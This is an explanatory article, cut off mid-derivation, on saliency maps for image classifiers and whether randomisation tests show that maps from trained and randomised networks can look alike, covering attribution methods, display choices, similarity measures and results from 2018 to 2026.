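# How people read saliency maps, and whether they can tell a trained network's map from a random network's

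## What is a saliency map, and what is the viewer asked to judge?

A saliency map is an image that shows a score for how important each part of an input is to a neural network's output. Researchers draw these maps mostly for image classifiers, networks that sort photographs or medical scans into categories. Bright patches mark high-scoring pixels, and people read them as an explanation of why the network chose its label. (Vision scientists use the same term for a map of where human eyes settle first.) Developers use saliency maps to look for faults in a network, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a recommendation.

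The procedure that computes the scores is called an attribution method, and there are many. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular methods produce nearly the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights. Can a person looking at such a map tell whether it came from a trained network, and what follows if they cannot? The answer depends a good deal on which scores the method computes, how software turns them into an image, and what the experimenter asks the person to decide.

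### Classifiers, scores and weights

An image classifier takes an image $x$, represented as a long list of pixel values, and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ it can choose from. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Many networks then use the softmax function, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_{k} e^{S_{k}}$, to convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw scores for visualisation, because a class's softmax value can rise without any change in its own score if the scores of the other classes fall.

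The network computes the scores from the image through layers of simple arithmetic. A unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. This function is usually the ReLU, $\max(z, 0)$, which replaces negative values with zero. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the whole image to produce a feature map, a grid that records how strongly a pattern occurs at each place. The architecture determines how many weights there are and how they connect, but what the network does with an image depends on their values.

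Before training, the weights are random numbers. Training runs labelled images through the network and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Simonyan and colleagues trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. An untrained network also computes class scores, but its highest-scoring class bears no relation to what the image contains. Because it has these scores, an attribution method can still produce a map for it.

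For example, a model for images of two pixels, $a$ and $b$, might learn the weights 2 and −1, so that its score is $f(x) = 2a - b$. For the image $a = 1$, $b = 3$, the score is −1.

### Attribution methods

The oldest of the common methods is the gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues justified using it on the grounds that, close to a given image, a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. If the score is $2a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are pixel values, the gradient is $(2, -1)$ for every image. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, so they kept the largest absolute derivative of the three.

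Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, $x \odot \partial S_c / \partial x$ (the circle stands for multiplication pixel by pixel). It estimates how much each pixel contributed to the score. For the small model, the contributions are $(2, -3)$, which add up to the score of −1. This method ranks $b$ first, while the gradient ranks $a$ first, even though we know exactly what $2a - b$ computes. The rankings differ because the gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so two maps can differ without either being wrong. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying by the input always gives a pixel with the value 0 a score of 0. If black has the code 0, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

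The gradient has a blind spot where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets no credit, though nothing else could have moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ (for images, usually an all-black one) and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

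$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives $x$ its full credit of 1. The method divides $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, among the pixels. The scores always add up to this difference, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

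For $2a - b$ at $a = 1$, $b = 3$, with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives $(2, -3)$, the same as gradient times input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* mistakenly gives half these scores for linear models. A linear model has the same gradient all along the path from the baseline to the input, so the integral of the gradient returns the full weights. Halved scores would also not add up to the output.

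SmoothGrad deals with visual noise. Raw gradient maps of photographs look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative jumps about between images that a person could not tell apart. They therefore add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big).$$

SmoothGrad thus gives the average sensitivity in a small neighbourhood of the image. The researchers judged by eye that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples. SmoothGrad changes nothing on the small model, because the gradient is $(2, -1)$ everywhere.

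Guided Backpropagation, which goes back to Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the calculation of the gradient itself. Software computes a gradient backwards, from the score through the layers to the pixels, and at each ReLU it normally blocks the signal wherever the unit was inactive. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every negative signal. With $f^l$ for a unit's activation and $R^{l+1}$ for the signal that arrives from the layer above, the rule is

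$$R^l = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^l > 0]\; R^{l+1}.$$

The method keeps only paths that raise the score at every step. The resulting maps are crisp, but in general they are no longer the derivative of the class score.

Grad-CAM works on a deeper layer instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each feature map to get a weight, and add up the weighted feature maps:

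$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The map shows where the patterns that favour the class occur in the image. A final ReLU removes everything that counts against the class. The map is coarse. For the classifier VGG-16, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. Multiplying the stretched grid by a Guided Backpropagation map gives Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the location shown by the grid with the fine lines of the Guided Backpropagation map.

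Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and shares it out backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require that the total relevance stay constant from layer to layer, so that the pixel scores again add up to the output. Each unit $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ down to its inputs $i$ in proportion to what they fed into it, their activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ik}$:

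$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k .$$

Practical versions add a small term to the denominator to keep it away from zero. In the small model, the output of −1 again splits into $(2, -3)$. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM don't apply to this model because it has no ReLU and no convolutional layer.

### From scores to a picture

These methods produce numbers, and somebody has to choose the colours that turn them into a picture. Smilkov and colleagues found this choice "surprisingly nuanced" and said it can greatly affect the impression a map makes.

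The usual first step is to normalise the scores, for instance by dividing them all by the largest absolute score so that they lie between −1 and 1. The gradient $(2, -1)$ becomes $(1, -0.5)$. This loses information about the size of the scores. A model with the score $20a - 10b$ is ten times as sensitive but yields the same picture, and a viewer can no longer check what Integrated Gradients scores add up to. Adebayo and colleagues, who normalised their maps in 2018, argued that such properties do not affect how people perceive the picture. A few extreme values can also spoil the scale. If one pixel has a score a hundred times the rest, everything else turns black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile to prevent this.

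A saliency map can either show or discard the sign of each score. An absolute-value display discards it and uses one colour, brighter for larger scores, so that pixel $a$ of the small model appears at full brightness and $b$ at half. A diverging display keeps the sign and uses two colours. The tissue-slide maps in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* are typical, with red for pixels that count for the class and blue for pixels that count against it. Which display is better depends on the images. In a standard set of handwritten digits the strokes are always white, so a positive gradient has a consistent meaning. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright ground and a bright ball on a dark ground produce opposite signs for the same object, and Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values. But a viewer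 of a one-colour map cannot see whether a pixel counted for the class or against it, and maps that differ only in sign look identical.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

Researchers who compare many maps need a numerical measure of similarity, and they must again decide whether to keep the signs of the scores. The Spearman rank correlation ranks each map's scores from lowest to highest and correlates the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The signed rank correlation uses the scores as they are, while the absolute rank correlation removes their signs before ranking. Flipping the signs of a random half of the pixels in a large map leaves its absolute correlation with the original at 1 but lowers the signed correlation to about 0. The absolute correlation corresponds to what a viewer of a one-colour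 display would see.

A rank correlation treats the map as a list and pays no attention to which pixels are neighbours. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the two maps in small windows instead. For two windows $u$ and $v$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{uv}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v) = \frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v + C_1)(2\sigma_{uv} + C_2)}{(\mu_u^2 + \mu_v^2 + C_1)(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + C_2)},$$

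where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero, and the final value is the average over all windows. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use a rule of thumb for intermediate values: an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. They chose these thresholds because SSIM can be very low. Two images of random noise, 229 pixels square, scored below 0.00023, and even natural images scored below 0.005. In the 2018 experiments, comparisons of gradient maps with random noise also gave values near zero on all three measures: averaged over 50 photographs, the signed rank correlation was −0.0005, the absolute rank correlation 0.0003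 and the SSIM 0.0003.

So a value of 0.3 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the bands are based on a comparison with noise, not on human judgments, so they don't show whether a person would confuse two maps with that value. Two maps that score 0.8 could still differ in one corner that lets a viewer tell them apart, while two that score 0.3 could both look like the outline of a bird to a casual viewer.

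### Three ways to randomise a network

A randomisation test compares the maps that one method gives for a trained network and for a randomised one. In the small model, replacing the weights 2 and −1 with, say, −0.4 and 0.7 changes the gradient map from $(2, -1)$ to $(-0.4, 0.7)$. The term "randomised network" can mean several things, and the 2018 experiments used all of them.

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one, but all its weights are random. A partly re-initialised network keeps some of what it learned, because the experimenter randomises only one layer, or several layers in order from the output down towards the image. Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, from the output down in 17 steps, the last of which left it untrained. After the early steps its scores were already useless, but its lower layers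 still responded to the edges and textures they had learned from photographs.

A network trained on shuffled labels has learned weights rather than random ones. The experimenter permutes the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 2, and trains the network until it reproduces more than 95 per cent of these labels by memorising them. On new images it does no better than guessing. If an untrained network's map resembles that of a network trained on the correct labels, the saliency method has responded little to the weights. If the shuffled-label network's map resembles it, the method has responded little to the relation between images and labels, though the weights may still have shaped the map.

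### Faithfulness, plausibility and the viewer's task

A saliency map can be judged on faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the network computes, or on plausibility, which is how well it matches what a person expects to matter. People easily confuse the two. A viewer can judge plausibility using only the photograph and their own expectations, but judging faithfulness requires changing the network or its input.

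Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of an image, recorded how far the class score moved, and correlated the result with the map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better, but its correlation is still modest. Masking also has a weakness as a test. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may drop only because the network never saw a picture with a hole in it during training.

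The same work on Grad-CAM includes a case where the maps were implausible but probably faithful. A network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses had maps that centred on the face and hair. These are implausible guides to who is a doctor, but the network probably did rely on them, because 78 per cent of the training images of doctors showed men and 93 per cent of those of nurses showed women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a balanced test rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The improvement fits the view that the network had relied on the face and hair, although retraining is less direct evidence than changing the hair in a photograph and measuring the change in the network's score.

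Experiments have asked viewers to judge three different things. The first is the map's source, and a task in which viewers pick out which maps came from the trained network is called a discrimination task. The second is the model's soundness, which viewers judge by saying whether the network is defective or whether they would use it. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants answered on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". The third is reliance, or whether the output depends on a particular feature, such as the animal in an image or the grass behind it.

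The experimenter establishes the correct answer to each question in a different way. The source of each map is on record. To test reliance, the 2022 study planted a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. One such signal was a hospital tag added to the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The researchers took untagged X-rays that the network had assigned to other classes, added the tag, and counted how many moved to the pre-puberty class. They called a network spurious if the share exceeded 85 per cent, and normal if it stayed below 10 per cent for every class and every signal they tried. Soundness is harder to establish because it depends on the intended use, but a bone-age classifier that relies on hospital tags is clearly unsound.

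A viewer can get one of these judgements right and another wrong. Suppose someone has learned that gradient maps of untrained networks look like static, and picks the trained network's map every time. Shown a map from the classifier that depends on hospital tags, the same person would correctly say that the network has been trained. But if the X-ray has no tag, the map may look just like a normal network's, and the viewer would have no sign of the defect. Randomised networks are unusual among defective models because anyone can expose them by testing them on new images, where an untrained or shuffled-label network does no better than chance. A network with a planted signal, however, can do very well on test images that contain the same signal.

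Conversely, people can pick out the better network from a type of map that doesn't let them identify the class, and here there are measurements. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps of photographs that contained objects of two classes, and asked which of the two a map depicted. With Guided Backpropagation, the workers were right 44 per cent of the time. In a separate study, 54 workers compared Guided Backpropagation maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated VGG-16 more reliable by 1.00 on average. It is unclear what they based this on; the better network's maps may just have looked tidier.

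A viewer can judge correctly whether a network is sound while holding a false belief about what it relies on. The viewer may see a bright patch over the hospital tag, conclude that the network uses the tag, and reject the network. But a map can also highlight the tag for a normal network whose output hardly changes when the tag appears, and the 2022 study includes a measure of this false alarm. A viewer who reads both maps the same way and rejects both networks is right about the one that uses the tag and wrong about the normal one.

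## How similar are the maps of trained and randomised networks?

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues took networks that classified well, replaced their weights or retrained them on nonsense labels, and compared the maps before and after. A map can help someone find faults in a network only if it depends on what the network learned, so it should look different once the learned weights are gone.

The researchers tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its five best guesses included the right class for 93.9 per cent of test photographs. They also tested two much smaller networks on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. One, with two convolutional layers, classified 99.2 per cent of test images correctly. The other, a multi-layer perceptron, which connects every unit to every unit in the next layer, got 98.7 per cent right. The researchers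 also trained both designs on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows items of clothing.

For the photographs, they added a fourth measure of similarity to SSIM and the two rank correlations. It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions in which brightness changes in each cell (a "histogram of gradients", or HOG), and correlates the two maps' records. Two maps that trace the same outline score high. Pairs of random maps scored below 0.08.

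### Re-initialising layers from the top down

In the main test, Adebayo and colleagues re-initialised the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, and compared the maps after every step. In each block of Inception v3, they also reset the biases and normalisation variables. The results were the same whether they drew the random values from a uniform or a truncated normal distribution.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps showed no change in any of the networks, however many layers were random. In the most striking example, Adebayo and colleagues had trained another network, Inception v4, to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays. For one X-ray, they found its Guided Backpropagation map "virtually indistinguishable" from the map of an Inception v4 with completely random weights. This is a single X-ray, but a radiologist with only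 the second map would see a crisp drawing of the bones and have no hint that the network was untrained.

Whether Grad-CAM maps change when the network is randomised depends partly on the measure. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed among the highest, close to that of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, yet Adebayo and colleagues counted it among the methods that pass. Grad-CAM maps are so coarse that large areas of them are smooth, which may keep SSIM high even when the bright patch has moved.

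For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the similarity depended on the measure. In the maps of a junco, the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. SSIM, HOG and the absolute rank correlation also showed this resemblance, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A made-up example with eight pixels shows how both can be true. Four pixels lie on the bird's outline and four in the background. The trained network gives the outline pixels scores of 9, 8, −8 and −9, the re-initialised network gives them 8, −9, 9 and −8, and both give the background pixels 0. The absolute rank correlation between the maps is 0.78 because both have large scores on the outline and zeros elsewhere. The signed rank correlation is 0 because the scores have opposite signs on two of the four outline pixels, so those pixels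 count for the class in one map and against it in the other.

A one-colour display discards the signs, which are the part that changed. The viewer sees a bird in both the trained and the randomised network's map, and since they expected one, nothing prompts them to doubt the map. A diverging display keeps the signs, but the viewer has to notice that red and blue have swapped among fine speckles along the same outline. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that naive visual inspection does not distinguish networks with a similar structure and very different weights.

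That conclusion rests on the researchers' own impression of the pictures and on the similarity scores. They tested no participants, and they noted that quantifying human visual perception was still an active area of research. A similarity score cannot replace a test with viewers, because what viewers notice may depend on whether they see the maps side by side or see only one, and on how many such maps they have seen before.

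The signed correlation alone would have been just as misleading. On Inception v3, the signed curves for the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients coincided, so a researcher who reported only that measure would have found no difference between the methods and missed the outline that survived in two of them.

### One layer at a time

In the top-down test, the layers nearest the image keep their learned weights until the last steps, so a map that depends on those layers could stay stable for most of the test. To isolate each layer's effect, Adebayo and colleagues re-initialised each layer in turn while leaving all the others as trained.

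The results matched the top-down test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same whichever layer was random, and the outline of the object persisted in Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. So the stability of the Guided Backpropagation maps did not hinge on the learned weights of any one layer, including the lowest ones, which in a trained network respond to edges. (A random network can still produce an edge-like map, for reasons that have to do with its architecture and the image itself.)

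### Training on shuffled labels

For the shuffled-label test, Adebayo and colleagues trained the small networks on digits and clothing until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the bright areas in the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps, which had not changed at all under re-initialisation, changed visibly this time but still highlighted parts of the image that would seem plausible to a casual viewer. For a handwritten 0, the network that had memorised random labels still had positive scores across most of the digit.

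The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input again changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained easy to recognise. The researchers thought an analyst could well mistake these maps for legitimate ones. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is black. Both methods give a black pixel a score of 0 under any network, so only the strokes can have nonzero scores. The finding therefore applies less to photographs, where few pixels are exactly black.

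### The extension to VGG-16

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, repeated the top-down test on VGG-16 and treated it as a software fault, in which a bug accidentally overwrites the weights before the network is used. They compared 17 types of attribution on 200 ImageNet photographs. Besides SSIM and both rank correlations, they computed the size of the change relative to the original map,

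$$\frac{\lVert e_{\text{orig}} - e_{\text{rand}} \rVert}{\lVert e_{\text{orig}} \rVert},$$

where $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the trained network's map and $e_{\text{rand}}$ the map after re-initialisation.

Deconvnet, DeepTaylor, PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and one preset of layer-wise relevance propagation, like Guided Backpropagation, produced maps that barely changed when the upper layers of VGG-16 were randomised. All of these methods alter the backward calculation. A different variant of layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks, and the researchers placed it among the methods that did better. Two maps labelled "layer-wise relevance propagation" may therefore depend on the upper layers to very different degrees, so a method's name is not enough to predict the result.

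In the same study, Adebayo and colleagues ran a milder version of the label test. They trained a classifier of birds and dogs after flipping 10 per cent of the training labels, and compared its maps for mislabelled images with those of a network trained on the correct labels. SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This similarity is not very surprising, because the flawed network still classified 88 per cent of test images correctly and so had learned much the same thing as the other. But it means the maps would give little help to a person searching the training data for wrong labels.

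### Maps from a network trained for something else

A fully trained network can also be the wrong one for the image. The 2020 study computed maps for Fashion-MNIST images with a network trained on clothing and with three others: one trained on handwritten digits, one on birds and dogs, and VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The table shows how similar the other networks' maps were to the clothing network's, averaged over 190 images, with SSIM first and rank correlation second. VarGrad, in the last row, works like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies instead of their average.

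| Method | Digits network | Birds-and-dogs network | VGG-16 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.01 | 0.46 / −0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 / 0.37 | 0.93 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.03 |

Integrated Gradients maps from the digits network had an SSIM of 0.69 with those from the clothing network, which is moderate visual similarity on the scale that Adebayo and colleagues later used. Their rank correlation was −0.003. A picture of a shirt yields a shirt-shaped map even from a network trained only on digits. The plain gradient passed the 2018 tests but still had an SSIM of 0.70 here, so passing them does not guarantee that its maps would reveal that a network was trained for another task.

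On the digits network, three methods kept a clear rank correlation: Guided Backpropagation, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which also scored 0.37. VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad cannot produce negative scores, which fits the idea that scrambled signs drive the other correlations to zero.

The black backgrounds in Fashion-MNIST images probably inflate some of the SSIM values, because Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives those areas a score of 0 for any network. The study also describes the resemblance as especially strong for VGG-16, but in its own results, SSIM was lower with VGG-16 than with the digits network for 12 of the 15 methods.

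### Tests from 2025 and 2026

VGG-16 and Inception v3 date from 2014 and 2015, and results for them may not hold for later networks. Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to mix information between them. Researchers have since run the re-initialisation test on a wide range of models. Most did so as a brief check on their own method, sometimes using a few dozen images or judging a handful by eye, so each result is weaker evidence than the broad comparisons of 2018 and 2020.

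SmoothGrad did worse in one of these tests than in the original ones. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop disease classifier on 40 images from its four apple classes. It reports the rank correlation with the trained network's map at each step of the randomisation. Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.39 when the final classifier was randomised and ended at 0.18. SmoothGrad's was still 0.75 after that step and 0.81 after the next, and fell to 0.32 only when earlier blocks were randomised too. *FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map. But the learned weights of the middle blocks evidently mattered too, because the correlation would have stayed high to the end if image structure alone had produced the map.

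SplitLRP, a recent method related to layer-wise relevance propagation, also produces nearly the same maps after partial randomisation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) re-initialised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 and found a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the original and new maps. An edge-like appearance, however, is a poor guide to whether a map depends on the weights. Maps from SEAMS, a method that searches for a set of pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output, can look like drawings of edges but change substantially after randomisation. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compared SEAMS maps on 100 ImageNet images before and after re-initialising every weight, and found a correlation of 0.28. The regions selected in the two maps overlapped by only 4 per cent of their combined area.

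For medical images, *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer and got contradictory results from different measures. After full randomisation, the map built into the model had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which looks like a clear failure of the randomisation test. However, the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top 10 per cent of patches overlapped by 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, which are always nearly the same when the numbers are all positive and similar in size. For example, if one map scores two patches 1.0 and 1.2 and another scores them 1.2 and 1.0, the ranking is reversed but the cosine is 0.98. How similar two such maps look depends on the display, and they look like opposites when stretched to the full colour range.

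In other vision transformers, maps mostly change when the network is randomised. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built a transformer variant that divides each class score among the image patches. The absolute rank correlation between the trained and randomised maps fell below 0.5 once the final layer was random, then levelled off. Jeanneret and colleagues took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test can't establish that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such checks as necessary but not sufficient. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports re-initialising the attention layers of DeiT-small, a compact transformer, and describes the resulting maps as destroyed, based on example images.

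How the network was trained may also matter. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) studied 11 convolutional networks and vision transformers, some trained from scratch and some pretrained on large image collections. Pretraining made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently bring them closer to the regions that annotators had marked.

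A saliency method may lose some of the information that separates a trained network from a random one when it condenses its calculation into a picture. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats layer-wise relevance propagation as a large set of paths that run from the output back to the pixels. The ordinary map adds up the paths at each pixel and discards their routes. The Hellinger distance instead compares two networks' full distributions of paths, and is 0 if they are the same. In the top-down test, this distance separated trained from randomised networks even where their maps stayed similar. Viewers see only the map, so they could not detect a difference that lies only in the paths, however carefully they looked or however much they practised.

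The evidence on vision-language models, which relate images to text, is indirect. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) tested Grad-ECLIP, a method designed for the vision-language model CLIP, on the image classifier ViT-B/16. The maps changed visibly as more layers were randomised, though this was again judged by eye. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) studies a task that vision-language models also perform, which is placing items in a common space where similar things lie close together. Its maps show which parts of an image bring it closer to another item or push it away. When a picture of a bee was compared with one of a fly, the map lost its structure after the first layer was randomised, whether randomisation started at the top or the bottom of the network.

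*READ* (2026) extends the test to a video network called VideoMamba. As a control, it includes two "maps" that ignore the network, one of which always points at the centre of the frame. Their correlation therefore stayed at 1.00 under randomisation, while the maps of all the real methods changed substantially. Integrated Gradients changed the most, as it also did in *qZACH-ViT*, although in 2018 it was one of the methods that preserved the outline. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the measures differ and a person might still recognise the object in a map with a low correlation.

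### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image, so a map can explain either the object's class or the position of one side of its box. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested three detectors on 15 images of everyday scenes. They used Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each, and scored by eye how strongly the maps responded to randomisation, with a maximum score of 7.

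All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the most recent detector, and 5 on the older SSD. On Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients scored 5 and Guided Backpropagation only 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method, although the gap on Faster R-CNN shows that the method also matters. Guided Backpropagation scored well on EfficientDet-D0 because it differs from the gradient only at ReLU units, and this detector has none, so the researchers were in effect testing the gradient.

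Faster R-CNN also exposed a weakness of SSIM. When the network's weights were random, its Guided Backpropagation maps showed a checkerboard pattern. SSIM stayed high because the pattern persisted, even though its centre moved across the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues write in one place that all the methods pass, because the maps changed in some respect, and in another that Faster R-CNN fails.

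For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained SSD on sonar images of marine debris, once with correct labels and once with random classes and noisy box positions. The maps differed in texture and, above all, in the size of the scores. In each of three examples, the largest score in one map was more than ten trillion times the largest score in the other. Normalisation hides that difference, so a viewer can see it only if the researchers print the original values beside the colour scale, as this team did.

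## Why does a random network's map still show the object?

An untrained network has learned nothing about birds or digits. If its map shows a bird, the shape must come from the photograph, which is used to calculate almost every saliency map. The shape can appear in the map when a method multiplies by the pixel values, when ReLU units switch on and off along an edge, or when a method changes the rules of the backward calculation. These explanations apply to different methods, and none covers every case.

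### Multiplication by the input

Because gradient times input multiplies by the pixel values, part of its map is a copy of the image. Take a strip of five pixels, $x = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0)$, in which two white pixels form a stroke on a black ground. Suppose two untrained networks have these gradients for the strip:

$$u = (0.3, -1.2, 0.8, -0.5, 0.9), \qquad v = (-0.7, 0.4, -0.6, 0.9, 0.1).$$

Neither has anything to do with the stroke. Their products with the image are

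$$x \odot u = (0, 0, 0.8, -0.5, 0), \qquad x \odot v = (0, 0, -0.6, 0.9, 0).$$

In a one-colour display, both maps show a stroke in the right place on a black background. To calculate the absolute rank correlation, we drop the signs and give tied scores their average rank. The ranks are then $(2, 2, 5, 4, 2)$ and $(2, 2, 4, 5, 2)$, and their correlation is $7/8 = 0.875$. With the signs kept, the ranks are $(3, 3, 5, 1, 3)$ and $(3, 3, 1, 5, 3)$. These orderings are exact opposites, so the signed correlation is −1. The absolute rank correlation between the two gradients alone is −0.8, so the multiplication produced the whole resemblance.

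The value of −1 is specific to these numbers. If random weights are as likely to give the gradient $-v$ as $v$, then for every pair of maps with a signed correlation of $r$ there is an equally likely pair with $-r$, so the average over many draws is 0. The absolute correlation cannot average to 0, because for this strip it is either 1, if both maps rank the two stroke pixels in the same order, or 0.875, if they don't. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input also had a signed correlation near 0 and a high absolute correlation on Inception v3.

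Adebayo and colleagues ran this experiment on real images in 2018. They kept the image fixed and replaced the gradient with random vectors drawn from a truncated normal or a uniform distribution. When they multiplied the image by these vectors, the structure of the image dominated the result, especially for sparse images, whose pixels are mostly zero.

The effect also occurs in photographs, but it is weaker. If the random derivatives have the same typical size $m$ everywhere, the expected absolute score of pixel $i$ is $m\,|x_i|$, and the map is a speckled copy of the photograph. The shade coded as zero depends on the software. If black is coded as −1 and white as 1, mid-grey areas are dark in the map and black areas are bright.

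Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x - x'$, the difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline it also multiplies by the pixel values. The same is true of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's response to an image with its response to a reference image, and of the standard form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Both can reduce to gradient times input in ReLU networks without additive constants. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM do not multiply by pixel values, so any object in their maps must come from something else.

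### Edges from a convolution and a ReLU

The example treated the random network's gradient as pure noise. That is right for a linear model with random weights, but a convolutional network's gradient also depends on the image, through the ReLU units. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a very small network, which applies one filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights across a greyscale image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them all up:

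$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \max(0, z_{ij}), \qquad z_{ij} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} w_{km}\, x_{i+k,\,j+m}.$$

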